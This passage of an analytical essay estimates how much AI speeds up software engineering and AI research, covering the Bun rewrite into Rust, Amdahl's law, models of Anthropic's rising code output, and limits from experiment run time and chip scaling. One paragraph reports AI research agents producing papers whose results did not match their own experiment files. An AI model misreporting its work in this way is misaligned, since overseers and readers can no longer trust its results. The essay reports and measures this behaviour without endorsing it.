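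A tenfold speedup would mean doing 80 hours' worth of unassisted work in an eight-hour day, and most days fell far short of that. In the second quarter of 2026, three quarters of the days contained work that would have taken less than 12 hours unassisted, or 1.5 times an eight-hour day. Some contributors may have done more than this, since Epoch AI counted only their changes to Codex's public code and they may have spent part of the day on something else.

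### The rewrite of Bun

Individual projects can go much faster than this. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. It had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, and its developers kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. Rust, another language, prevents many such bugs because its compiler rejects code that contains them.

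*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving all of Bun to Rust in 11 days with a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Sumner and Claude first spent about three hours working out how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote this up as a guide. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448, with about 64 agents working at once at the peak. One agent wrote each translation, and at least two others, which saw only the new code, checked it for mistakes. None of the code worked at first. Agents fixed the errors the compiler reported, then the failures in Bun's test suite, until every test passed. Sumner watched for problems and had Claude fix them by changing the process that produced the code instead of correcting the code by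 hand.

The work took 11 days instead of an estimated year, which makes it about 33 times faster. If Sumner did alone what would have taken three people, the saving in engineers' time was nearer 100-fold. Even if the estimate of a year is three times too long, the work was about 11 times faster. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Some of this needs discounting. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model. The 11 days cover only the work up to when the Rust code replaced the Zig code in the project's main version. The team then carried out security reviews and fixed 19 new bugs. The team would also never have spent a year on the rewrite by hand, so the rewrite was worth less to them than three years of an engineer's work. But it was still useful, since the new version fixed 128 bugs. The programmer Willison (2026) found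 the names of 563 Rust files in a copy of Claude Code, which indicates that the new Bun already runs on millions of devices.

The rewrite went so fast largely because the old program served as a precise specification. Agents could read the Zig version to find out what a piece of code should do. Bun's test suite also made the result easy to check. The tests were written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they worked on the Rust version without changes, and a full run made more than a million separate checks. The work also split easily into files that agents could translate at the same time.

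Gaps in the tests let the 19 new bugs through. In one case, a temporary value in the translation cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Every test passed, but some real projects hit the limit.

A smaller rewrite had the same advantages. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used Claude Code and Codex to translate part of a JavaScript engine from C++ into about 25,000 lines of Rust. It took two weeks, compared with "multiple months" by hand, and the new code's output had to match the old code's byte for byte. If "multiple months" means two to six, the speedup is between 4 and 13. The developer steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts, so human attention may have limited the speedup.

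Building something new is harder to speed up, because there is no old program to compare it with. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that a small team at OpenAI used AI agents to write all the code for an internal product, about a million lines, in five months, an estimated tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked tools and a clear structure to work in. As the agents produced more code, the team's capacity to test the product became the bottleneck.

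The engineers responded by building more of the checking into the project. They set strict rules for how its parts could depend on one another, enforced the rules automatically, and let Codex operate the product to find and fix bugs. They had been spending every Friday cleaning up the agents' poor code, until they automated much of that too.

Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product, so the code was useful. But the tenfold figure is a comparison with the time needed to write the same code by hand, and engineers working by hand would probably have written much less of it. This matters less for Bun, because the old program determined what the new one had to do.

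### The same model in everyday work

Soon after Bun's rewrite, an interruption in access to Fable 5 made it possible to see how the model affected more ordinary work. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and three days later a US export control directive cut off access for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test that uses real software problems. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

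Losing and regaining access to Fable 5, the better model, made no clear difference. Developers merged 1.4 percentage points more of their pull requests within a week when they had it (interval −1.4 to 4.3). Hua also looked at other model upgrades in 2026 and found that developers who switched to a newer model merged 2.4 percent more pull requests a week than those who didn't (interval −4.9 to 10.2 percent).

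Hua compared one capable model with another, so the result doesn't show how much AI helps compared with having none. Developers were already merging more than 90 percent of pull requests, so that share had little room to grow. In a sample, 95 percent of merges were by the person who had written the request. The weekly count has no such ceiling, but a trivial change adds as much to it as a very difficult one.

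Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents tasks the older model could already do. If so, a better model helps only when someone gives it a harder task, as Sumner did.

### What already goes ten times faster

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that when AI can easily check its own work, it can write tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat this for as long as someone is willing to pay. It still makes poor decisions, but the tests expose many of them and it can try again. Without such tests, AI often misses its mistakes, and they remain in the product.

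The essay describes a trial of AI on two software projects that would each take between 3 and 30 person-years. After a person spent an hour or two preparing, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work almost by itself. The code was low quality, and the AI needed reminders to keep going and to clean up after itself.

AI can fail even at tasks that suit it well. Redwood Research estimated in March 2026 that AI could succeed half the time on easily checked tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, but nine times out of ten only on much shorter ones.

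Engineering can therefore already go ten or more times faster when an existing program or a precise description defines what the result should do, and tests can easily check it. Translating a program into another language is the clearest example, and building a replacement for existing software is probably another. Many Cadillac tasks also go this fast, but they add little value. Engineers working on new products can plausibly produce code ten times faster if they build the checks as they go, though there is no good evidence of a tenfold gain in value.

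AI speeds up changes to mature software, where reviewers apply standards that nobody has fully written down, by far less than tenfold. The speedup is also far below tenfold for deciding what to build, judging whether it is good and getting people to use it. For an engineer's job as a whole, the median gain in value reported in METR's survey was no more than a factor of 2, and respondents may have overestimated it.

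Large speedups on a few tasks don't make the whole job ten times faster if everything else speeds up only a little. Suppose AI makes work like the Bun rewrite 30 times faster and everything else 1.5 times faster. If such work used to take up 30 percent of an engineer's time, the whole job now goes about twice as fast. For the whole job to go ten times faster, such work must have taken up about 90 percent of the engineer's time.

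## From faster coding to a more productive researcher

The effect of faster coding on a researcher's total output depends on how much of her time coding used to take and on what she does with the time she saves. It also depends on how long she waits for experiments and on the supply of chips, but the calculations here leave those out.

### Amdahl's law

The simplest estimate comes from Amdahl's law. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors, but it applies to any job of which only a part gets faster:

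speedup of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of time the part used to take and s is how many times faster it now goes. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding. If coding goes ten times faster, the same work takes 22 hours, so she gets 1.8 times as much done. If AI wrote the code instantly, the work would still take 20 hours and the speedup would be 2.

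The blog Muratbuffalo applied the formula to the results of Demirer and colleagues, who found that AI tools raised developers' commits 2.8-fold but their releases only 1.3-fold. If commits stand for the part of the job that got faster and releases for the whole job, p is 36 percent. Earlier generations of tools give similar values, 35 and 32 percent. With p at 35 percent, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases only about 1.5-fold. The estimate depends on what is counted, since replacing commits with lines of code, which rose 17.3-fold, lowers p to 24 percent.

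The real gain can be smaller than the formula implies, because faster coding can create other work. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the company produced more code. If our researcher spends five extra hours a week reviewing what AI wrote, the work that used to fill her week takes 27 hours instead of 22, and the speedup falls from 1.8 to 1.5. Anthropic now has Claude review proposed changes as well, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

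### Doing more of what has become cheap

The gain can also be larger, because Amdahl's law assumes that the researcher wants code and other work in the same proportions as before. To keep those proportions when coding is ten times faster, she would code for 3.6 hours a week and spend the other 36.4 on everything else. She would get 1.8 times as much of both.

But now that code takes so little time to write, she may want more of it, such as ten versions of a data filter instead of two. If she still codes for 20 hours a week, her output rises 3.2-fold by METR's square-root formula, as it did for the engineer with her documents and pull requests.

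Amdahl's law counts only the time saved on her old tasks, which Cunningham and Whitfill treat as a lower limit on the gain in value. How far the gain exceeds this limit depends on the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, usually written σ (sigma). If she divides her time in the best way, then:

gain in output = (p × s^(σ−1) + 1 − p)^(1/(σ−1))

The formula reduces to Amdahl's law when σ is 0 and becomes s^p when σ is 1. Economists call two inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. How much faster coding raises a researcher's productivity depends on σ. If she used to code half the time and now codes ten times faster, she is 1.8 times as productive if σ is 0, 2.3 times if it is 0.5, 3.2 times if it is 1 and 5.5 times if it is 2.

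### What eight times as much code implies

In July 2026, Kwa avoided much of this problem by starting from how much code people produce instead of how fast they write it. The data came from Anthropic, where code merged per person per day had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It was 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged.

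Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, roughly the median of the figures people told him were reasonable, and that AI doesn't help with anything else. With σ at 1, people keep dividing their time as before, so the amount of other work stays constant while the amount of code rises eightfold. Output then rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8, which is an estimate of the serial labor speedup.

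The result depends heavily on p, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. The general formula is 8^p, which gives 2 if p is one third and 4.3 if it is 70 percent. Muratbuffalo puts the usual share for software developers at 20 to 40 percent, which would give 1.5 to 2.3.

The value of σ, on the other hand, hardly matters. For each value, Kwa calculated how fast coding must have become for people to choose to write eight times as much code:

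| σ | Coding speedup | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code and other work are complements, extra code adds little without more of the other work, so people would write eight times as much code only if writing it took very little time. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, coding must have become 23 times faster. It then takes 17 percent of their time instead of half, leaving time for 1.7 times as much other work.

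If coding and other work are substitutes, people spend more of their time coding and less on other work. With σ at 2, they spend 83 percent of their time coding, so a 4.8-fold speedup in coding is enough to produce eight times as much code. The extra code makes up for their doing only a third as much other work.

The results are so similar partly by luck. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on the logarithm of the gain is approximately

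p(1 − p) × (−ln M + (ln M)²/2) × (σ − 1)

where M is the increase in code. The middle term is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, and only 0.08 when M is 8. For an increase that is much larger, σ matters a great deal.

Kwa also used the eightfold figure to rule out low values of σ. He finds it reasonable to believe that coding at Anthropic is less than 23 times faster and still takes more than 17 percent of people's time, which implies that σ is at least 0.5. Demirer and colleagues estimated σ at only 0.25, but in Kwa's model that would require coding to be about 270 times faster and take 1.5 percent of researchers' time, which is hard to believe.

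The two estimates may differ because Demirer and colleagues studied how public software projects turn code into releases, which isn't the same as research. Or σ may really be low, and Anthropic's staff may write more code than is useful. Kwa's model excludes such overproduction because it assumes that people divide their time optimally.

In a more detailed version of the model, AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. For example, if coding time used to be split evenly between the two, low-stakes code might now go 22.6 times faster and high-stakes code 2.8 times faster. Output would then rise by a factor of 2.5. Over the range of time shares Kwa considers plausible, the factor is between 2.3 and 2.7.

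### Reasons the gain may be smaller

AI may write more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who had worked both with and without AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use it. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83. Dividing Anthropic's increase in code by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code and a gain of 2.1, or between 1.8 and 2.1 in the more detailed model.

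Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the total by much more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times its old level, and its newer models don't seem much wordier, so most of the later rise to 8 times must have another cause. But he adds that the code could become more bloated if coding gets so fast that nobody has time to read it.

Some of the code may also do things that barely matter. If such code is worth a tenth as much as ordinary code, it would have to make up about 56 percent of the lines to bring the gain down from 2.8 to 2. The model assumes that each additional line is worth less than the one before, so the 2.8 already includes part of this discount.

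Useful code doesn't necessarily help research, either. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that this work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly worth making, but they are weak evidence of how fast the company finds better training methods. Kwa notes that if the gains are mostly in jobs outside research, the research speedup is lower.

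Separate figures for research teams would help. METR had access to some when it assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026, according to a summary quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But the published version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it.

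The assumption that people divide their time well is harder to check. Suppose σ is 0.5 and coding is eight times faster, but researchers enjoy working with AI so much that they still code half the time. They produce eight times as much code, as Anthropic reported, but their output rises only 1.8-fold. With σ at 0.25, it rises 1.3-fold. The eightfold figure can't distinguish these cases from Kwa's, because it doesn't show how people spend their time. Kwa thinks the problem probably gets worse as AI gets more useful.

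Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR who worked on the 2025 trial, agrees that a single researcher could plausibly be twice as productive. But he thinks Kwa infers too much from one metric. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. The square-root formula then gives a 1.6-fold productivity gain.

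Rush also questions who is included in the average. Anthropic divides the total by the number of people who contributed any code in the previous twelve months. If people who rarely write code dropped out of that group, the average would rise even if nobody produced more. Kwa thinks this is unlikely and points out that newcomers from jobs such as sales would probably lower the average.

After weighing these problems, Kwa arrives at a central estimate of about 2.5. In the Redwood Research essay of April 2026, Greenblatt had guessed 1.55 for Anthropic's staff as a whole and 1.75 for research engineering alone. Anthropic's March poll asked 130 people on its research teams to compare their output with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was 4, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Because the objections easily bring Kwa's figure below 2, anything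 from about 1.5 to 3 seems reasonable for the middle of 2026.

### What a tenfold researcher would need

With σ at 1 and half of the time going to code, output rises by the square root of the increase in code. A tenfold gain therefore requires 100 times as much code as before AI, or 12.5 times what Anthropic's staff were merging per person in the second quarter of 2026. At this level, σ matters a great deal:

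| σ | Largest possible gain from faster coding alone | Code needed for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 2 | impossible |
| 0.5 | 4 | impossible |
| 0.8 | 32 | about 340 times as much |
| 1 | no limit | 100 times as much |
| 2 | no limit | 36 times as much |

If σ is below about 0.7, no amount of code makes a researcher ten times as productive unless AI also speeds up the rest of the job. Kwa's lower limit of 0.5 for σ doesn't show whether σ is below 0.7.

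By October 2026, Anthropic staff using its best internal model estimated in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). That was double their estimate from a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

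If σ is 1, a twelvefold gain from coding alone would require 144 times as much code, or 18 times the second-quarter level. Code per person rose 2.3-fold in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.4-fold in the second, so an 18-fold rise by October is very unlikely. Either AI had begun to help a lot with work other than coding or, more probably, the poll estimates were much too high.

The gain is larger if AI also speeds up work other than coding. With σ at 1, the gain is the square root of the product of the increase in code and the speedup of other work. If AI makes other work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. A tenfold gain would take 50 times as much code if other work goes twice as fast, and 20 times as much if it goes five times as fast. If code stays at 8 times its old level, other work would have to go 12.5 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain would require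 other work to go five times as fast even if coding were instant.

Some of the other work looks fairly easy to speed up. The essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* lists running and monitoring experiments, fixing minor faults when a job starts, checking for suspicious logic, and spotting anomalies in data. These tasks take up a lot of researchers' time, and AI companies can collect many examples of them to train on. AI can therefore make researchers much faster even if it can't complete a research project by itself.

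Choosing and interpreting experiments is harder. Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared that suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's suggestion better in 51 percent of cases for the best model of November 2025, and in 64 percent for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

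These moments were picked because the researcher had gone wrong. In 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. A researcher who always followed Claude would have lost many good ideas. But using it as a second opinion could help her avoid some detours, if she can tell when to follow its suggestions.

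AI does better at choosing experiments when people have already defined success. In another Anthropic project, agents looked for ways to have a weaker model supervise the training of a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to the large models in Anthropic's products.

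If people keep the job of setting direction, the time it takes limits how productive they can become. Anthropic describes this job as a single-digit percentage of the work. At 5 percent, a researcher spends two hours of a 40-hour week on it, so she could get at most 20 times as much done, even if AI did the rest instantly. To be ten times as productive, she would have to spend 20 hours a week choosing directions. If Thane was right that much of research is senior people thinking about what to try, the share is higher, and at 20 percent the limit is a fivefold gain. She could exceed that limit by deciding faster, but Owen's interviewees warned that a poor choice wastes all the work that follows.

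## Why the running time of experiments limits the gain

The calculations so far left out the time experiments take to run. Suppose a researcher spends five days evaluating her last data filter and writing the next version, then waits five days while a model trains on the filtered text. If AI makes her part ten times faster, it takes half a day, so each round lasts 5.5 days instead of ten and she completes rounds only 1.8 times as fast.

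In general, if runs take a share f of each research cycle and everything else becomes ten times faster:

speedup of the cycle = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/10)

This is Amdahl's law with the runs as the part that doesn't get faster.

| Share of the cycle that runs take today (f) | Speedup of the cycle | Speedup if everything else took no time | Share that runs take after the tenfold speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
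| 10% | 5.3 | 10 | 53% |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 81% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 91% |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 96% |

If experiment runs take up only a tenth of the research cycle and don't get faster, speeding up the rest of the work tenfold makes the whole cycle about five times as fast.

When each experiment must wait for the previous one's result, a tenfold speedup of the cycle requires each run to take less than a tenth of the time the whole cycle takes today. In the example, a tenfold speedup leaves one day per cycle. The researcher's part takes half a day, so training would have to finish in the other half, ten times faster than now.

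### How much of the cycle runs take

Few studies have directly measured f for human researchers, but several have timed AI agents that do research on their own. In *VibeTraining-Bench*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave six agents eight chips and 16 to 24 hours to improve a small language model at tasks such as fixing software bugs and solving competition mathematics. The agents chose training data, adjusted the training method, trained new versions and submitted them for scoring.

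Waiting for training and scoring took 35 to 95 percent of the elapsed time. The 35 percent figure is probably too low, because the records do not account for 36 percent of that run's time. The share was 63 to 88 percent for software bugs and 76 to 91 percent for mathematics.

Experiments also took most of the time in Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, where three agents produced 117 computer science papers from start to finish. The share was lower in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), where each experiment was a short simulation. The AI researcher's own reading, editing and planning took 41 percent of the 62 hours, leaving 59 percent for the experiments.

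These shares are for agents that already read and write code very quickly, so they belong in the last column of the table rather than the first. If an agent spends 80 percent of its time on runs and does everything else ten times faster than a person, a person doing the same project would spend about 29 percent of their time on runs. By the same calculation, 63 percent for an agent corresponds to 15 percent for a person, and 95 percent to 66 percent.

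That range is rough. The factor of ten is an assumption, and agents with a fixed deadline may train for longer because they have the time. The experiments were also small, while some experiments at AI companies take weeks. Still, judging by these numbers, f is often well above a tenth, and agents like these have little to gain from thinking faster. If an agent that spends 80 percent of its time on runs became ten times faster at everything else, its research would go only about 1.2 times faster.

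Experiment runs don't always take up most of a project's time, even when an agent does the research. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a project that lasted about ten weeks and involved some 150 jobs on a shared cluster. The median substantive run took 2.5 hours. If that was typical of all the jobs and they ran one at a time, they took only about 16 days in total. The other eight weeks or so would have gone to activities such as queueing and the agent's own work, and more or faster labor could shorten only part of that time.

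### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time one experiment takes to produce a result, and throughput is the number of results per week. A company can raise throughput by running more experiments at once, but this does not reduce latency.

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) gives a simple formula for throughput:

trials per hour = N × η / τ

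N is the number of agents working at once, and τ (tau) is the time in hours that one trial takes, including training, evaluation, queueing and logging. The efficiency η (eta) is 1 if the agents don't slow one another down. In a test with short training runs, one agent completed 2.26 trials an hour and ten agents sharing their findings together completed 18.15, so η was 0.80.

Throughput therefore rose eightfold, but each of the ten agents took about 33 minutes per trial, compared with about 27 minutes for the single agent. Ten agents would be eight times as fast at trying out a long list of independent settings, but no faster than one at running a chain of experiments in which each depends on the last.

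Where experiments are short, research may go more than ten times faster even with the wait for results. *SplatLab* (2026) describes an AI system that does research on 3D Gaussian splatting, a way of building three-dimensional scenes from photographs. It reports that a cycle of reading, experimenting and writing up that takes a graduate student months now takes days, and that chip throughput determines the pace of discovery. But the system extends published methods that it has already reproduced, and judges success by a standard measure of image quality. Experiments on large language models take longer and often have less clear measures of success.

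### Why more chips shorten a run only up to a point

In each step of a training run, the chips process a batch of examples and combine the results to adjust the model's parameters once. The next step uses the adjusted model, so it can't begin until the current step ends. More chips can share the work within a step, but each then has less to do and spends a larger share of its time exchanging results.

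The usual remedy is a larger batch, which gives each chip enough work. It also averages each adjustment over more examples, so the adjustments are more accurate and the run needs fewer steps. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example from 2017, in which researchers cut the training time of an image-recognition model from 29 hours on 8 chips to one hour on 256, with a batch 32 times as large and no loss of accuracy.

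Eventually the adjustments are accurate enough that averaging over more examples barely helps. The batch size around which this happens is called the critical batch size. Li and colleagues use a formula from earlier work:

steps needed = minimum number of steps × (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of steps. With a batch ten times larger, it needs 1.1 times the minimum. Using ten times as many chips therefore makes the run at most 1.8 times faster and takes 5.5 times as much compute. A run that starts well below the critical batch size has more to gain. If its batch is a tenth of the critical size, making the batch ten times larger cuts the number of steps by a factor of 5.5.

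*Power Lines* (2025) describes how this limit appeared with Google's language model BERT. A new training method with much larger batches cut training from three days to 76 minutes. But when the researchers doubled the batch again, to about 16.8 million tokens (short pieces of text), training got no faster. *Power Lines* predicts a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens for this model.

Li and colleagues found a similar limit in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. The model learned about equally well per answer with batches of 64 to 1,024 questions, but less well with batches of 2,048 or 4,096.

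Better training methods can ease this limit somewhat. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports that the critical batch size is close to zero at the start of training, rises quickly and then levels off. Starting with small batches and enlarging them during training let a billion-parameter model reach a slightly better result in 43 percent fewer steps. If each step takes as long as before, the run is about 1.75 times as fast.

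Communication between chips is a separate limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated that once chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, the fraction of their speed that they use falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Training ten times faster would then take 22 to 32 times as many chips and two to three times as many chip-hours.

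This matters less for small models. *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that training speed rose almost in proportion to the number of machines, up to 128. But the largest model had only 350 million parameters, and performance was already falling as models grew. Processing examples faster also helps only while the batch is small enough for the model to learn from efficiently.

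Training time also has a minimum, because even the smallest operation takes some time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication, the basic operation in training, on Nvidia's A100 chip. They put the time for eight chips in one machine to exchange results at around 10 microseconds. In their simplified model, a network with 100 layers needs 400 multiplications in a row for each training step. If each also requires an exchange, a step takes at least 6 milliseconds, and a run of 100,000 steps takes at least ten minutes. Adding chips would not shorten it further. In 2024, training runs were far from this minimum. A single multiplication typically took 1 to 10 milliseconds, so batch size and communication are likely to limit a run first.

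MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, an industry benchmark, measures the combined effect of these factors by timing how long a model takes to train to a set quality. The table shows results from June 2026 for GPT-OSS 20B on Nvidia's GB300 chips. The first two come from *MLPerf® Training 6.0*, in which the cloud company Nebius reports its own results, and the third comes from Nvidia.

| Chips | Minutes | Speedup over 8 chips | Chip-hours |
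|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75.3 | 1 | 10 |
| 72 | 18.2 | 4.1 | 22 |
| 512 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 63 |

A tenfold speedup of a run is therefore possible, but here it took 64 times as many chips and over six times as many chip-hours. Different companies produced the results, so software differences may explain part of the gap. As a rough guide, 512 chips could finish 64 such experiments in 75 minutes if each ran on eight chips, or ten if each used all the chips in turn. A company might accept that trade for an urgent question, but doing so for every question would mean running far fewer experiments.

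Using more chips can even produce a worse model. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) studied models trained on the same text many times, which companies may have to do as they run short of new text. With a fixed deadline, a small batch on fewer chips sometimes produced a better model than a large batch on more chips.

### Running experiments before knowing which ones matter

A researcher can also save time without shortening each run, by starting several runs before she knows which she will need. If a method involves three decisions with two options each, she could settle them one at a time in three rounds of experiments, or test all eight combinations at once and finish in one round.

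Each additional decision between two options doubles the number of combinations. Ten decisions would take a researcher ten rounds and about eleven runs if she settled them in order, but 1,024 runs if she tested every combination at once. She can skip the least promising combinations, which saves compute but risks missing the best one. She can run the tests in parallel only if she knows the options in advance. If her next idea comes from a surprising result, she has to wait for that result.

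### Smaller models and shorter runs

Researchers already test most ideas on smaller models, which train faster, but the results may not hold for larger ones. A separate small test also adds a round of experiments, which is a minor delay in a six-month project but a major one in a project meant to take a week.

A researcher can also stop a run as soon as its result looks clear. This saves the most time on ideas that fail badly. But she is likely to discard ideas whose benefits appear late, and she may keep ideas that only look good early. For example, a very strict data filter might do better than a looser one only until the model runs out of new text.

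Shortening the evaluation makes its results less reliable. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, the agent GPT-5.6 Sol tested some changes on 30 software problems instead of the full 150. One change made the model submit its work when it got stuck, and the number of problems solved rose from seven to eight. Chance can easily move such a score by two or three, so the agent learned little from the difference. It later ran the full evaluation, which took longer.

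Agents sometimes save time by not doing experiments properly. Zhang and colleagues report that Kimi Code took 4.1 hours and Claude Code took 13. In 77 percent of Kimi Code's papers, the results didn't match the files its experiments had produced, compared with 31 percent for Claude Code. Speed doesn't explain all of the difference, since Codex took 6.8 hours and had such mismatches in only 5 percent of its papers.

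### Several projects at once

A researcher can also work on something else while she waits. In the example at the start of this section, she spent five days working and five days waiting, so even without AI she could alternate between two projects and never be idle. With AI, her work takes half a day and the run still takes five days, so she could keep eleven projects going. Each project would finish only 1.8 times faster, but she would get ten times as many results as she could by alternating between two projects without AI.

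That requires ten times as many runs at any moment, and so ten times as many chips unless the runs get smaller. She also has to keep track of eleven projects. Because the projects run at the same time, none can draw on the final results of the others.

In an online discussion, one person thought it plausible that AI could make machine-learning research thirty times faster by turning people's ideas into finished experiments. Another was skeptical, pointing out that if a paper's worth of progress takes six months today, a thirtyfold speedup would mean making it in six days. People would then need an idea good enough for a paper every six days, and would have to keep up with a literature growing just as fast. The first person conceded that a thirtyfold speedup looked less plausible if people still had to supply all the high-level ideas.

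The first person had imagined working on perhaps four projects at once, each going eight times faster. The skeptic doubted that most people could do this if they were responsible for the whole design of each project, from choosing the measurements to deciding what to try next.

### A device that returns results after N minutes

The skeptic proposed a thought experiment about a device that takes moderately detailed instructions for an experiment and returns the result after N minutes, no matter how many experiments it receives, as long as they don't use unreasonable amounts of compute. The skeptic asked whether a researcher with this device could do as much in one working day as four copies of herself would do in a week without it, and keep this up for months after the easy ideas had run out. With five working days in a week, that would make her twenty times as productive.

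The device has unlimited throughput, so only latency and her own thinking slow the researcher down. After writing the question down, the skeptic found such a gain more plausible if N was small, but still quite hard if N was 60 minutes.

The other person thought the answer was probably yes for realistic values of N, provided the device understood instructions well and asked about anything unclear. The main worry was running out of ideas, since four people working for a week have much more time to think of them than one person working for a day.

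The skeptic's wild guess was that a realistic N would be between 15 minutes and a day, of which writing the code and starting the experiment might take between five minutes and an hour. If N were a day, nearly all of it would go to running the experiment, so faster coding would hardly help.

The number of rounds the researcher can complete depends heavily on N. In an eight-hour day, she can fit about 32 rounds in sequence on each project if N is 15 minutes, and 8 if it is 60, leaving out her own thinking time. If each of the four copies normally completes two rounds a day, each completes ten in a working week. At 15 minutes, the device gives her ample time to match that. At 60 minutes, she falls slightly short even if she responds instantly, and with four projects she has on average only 15 minutes to study each result and decide what to do next. If N is a full day, she completes only one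 round per project, compared with ten for each copy, and can make up the difference only by running many experiments at once and guessing well.

The skeptic's objection applies mainly to human researchers. If AI could do the whole job, a company could have thirty times as many researchers and produce thirty times as many papers. But each paper would still take six months, so a line of research that needed five papers in a row would still take two and a half years.

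### What five AI researchers expected

In March 2024, Forethought asked its five interviewees a more extreme version of this question. It asked them to imagine that AI had replaced every employee of their company with 30 copies, each as skilled as the original and able to think 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times as much labor. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent pace, with enough extra to run the copies.

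Each researcher estimated how much faster a past project would have gone, and how quickly AI would make the progress that would otherwise take several years or decades. The table shows their answers converted into speedups.

| Researcher | A past project | 3 to 5 years of AI progress | 10 or more years of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 to 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 | no estimate |
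| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly much more | no estimate | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 | 5 to 10 |

Forethought summarizes the researchers' estimates as a 2- to 20-fold speedup in AI progress, and the researchers stressed how unsure they were. Most of the estimates are below tenfold even with 900 times the labor, so a tenfold increase in labor would presumably produce a smaller speedup.

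Most of the five researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. The copies could design, code and analyze experiments much faster, but their faster thinking wouldn't shorten the time a model takes to train. One researcher listed many things that abundant labor could improve, including the model's design, its data and the numerical precision of training, but said that testing them all would still require compute.

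The interviewees didn't always separate running time from the supply of chips. For example, the backlog of experiments that one researcher described was due to a shortage of chips.

The researchers disagreed widely about single projects. With 30 in place of 10 in the cycle formula, a project speedup of 1.5 implies that about two thirds of the original project was unavoidable waiting, while a speedup of 10 implies only 7 percent. This calculation leaves out what the additional copies contribute. Their past projects are unlikely to have differed that much, so the researchers seem to have disagreed about how much shorter the experiments themselves could become.

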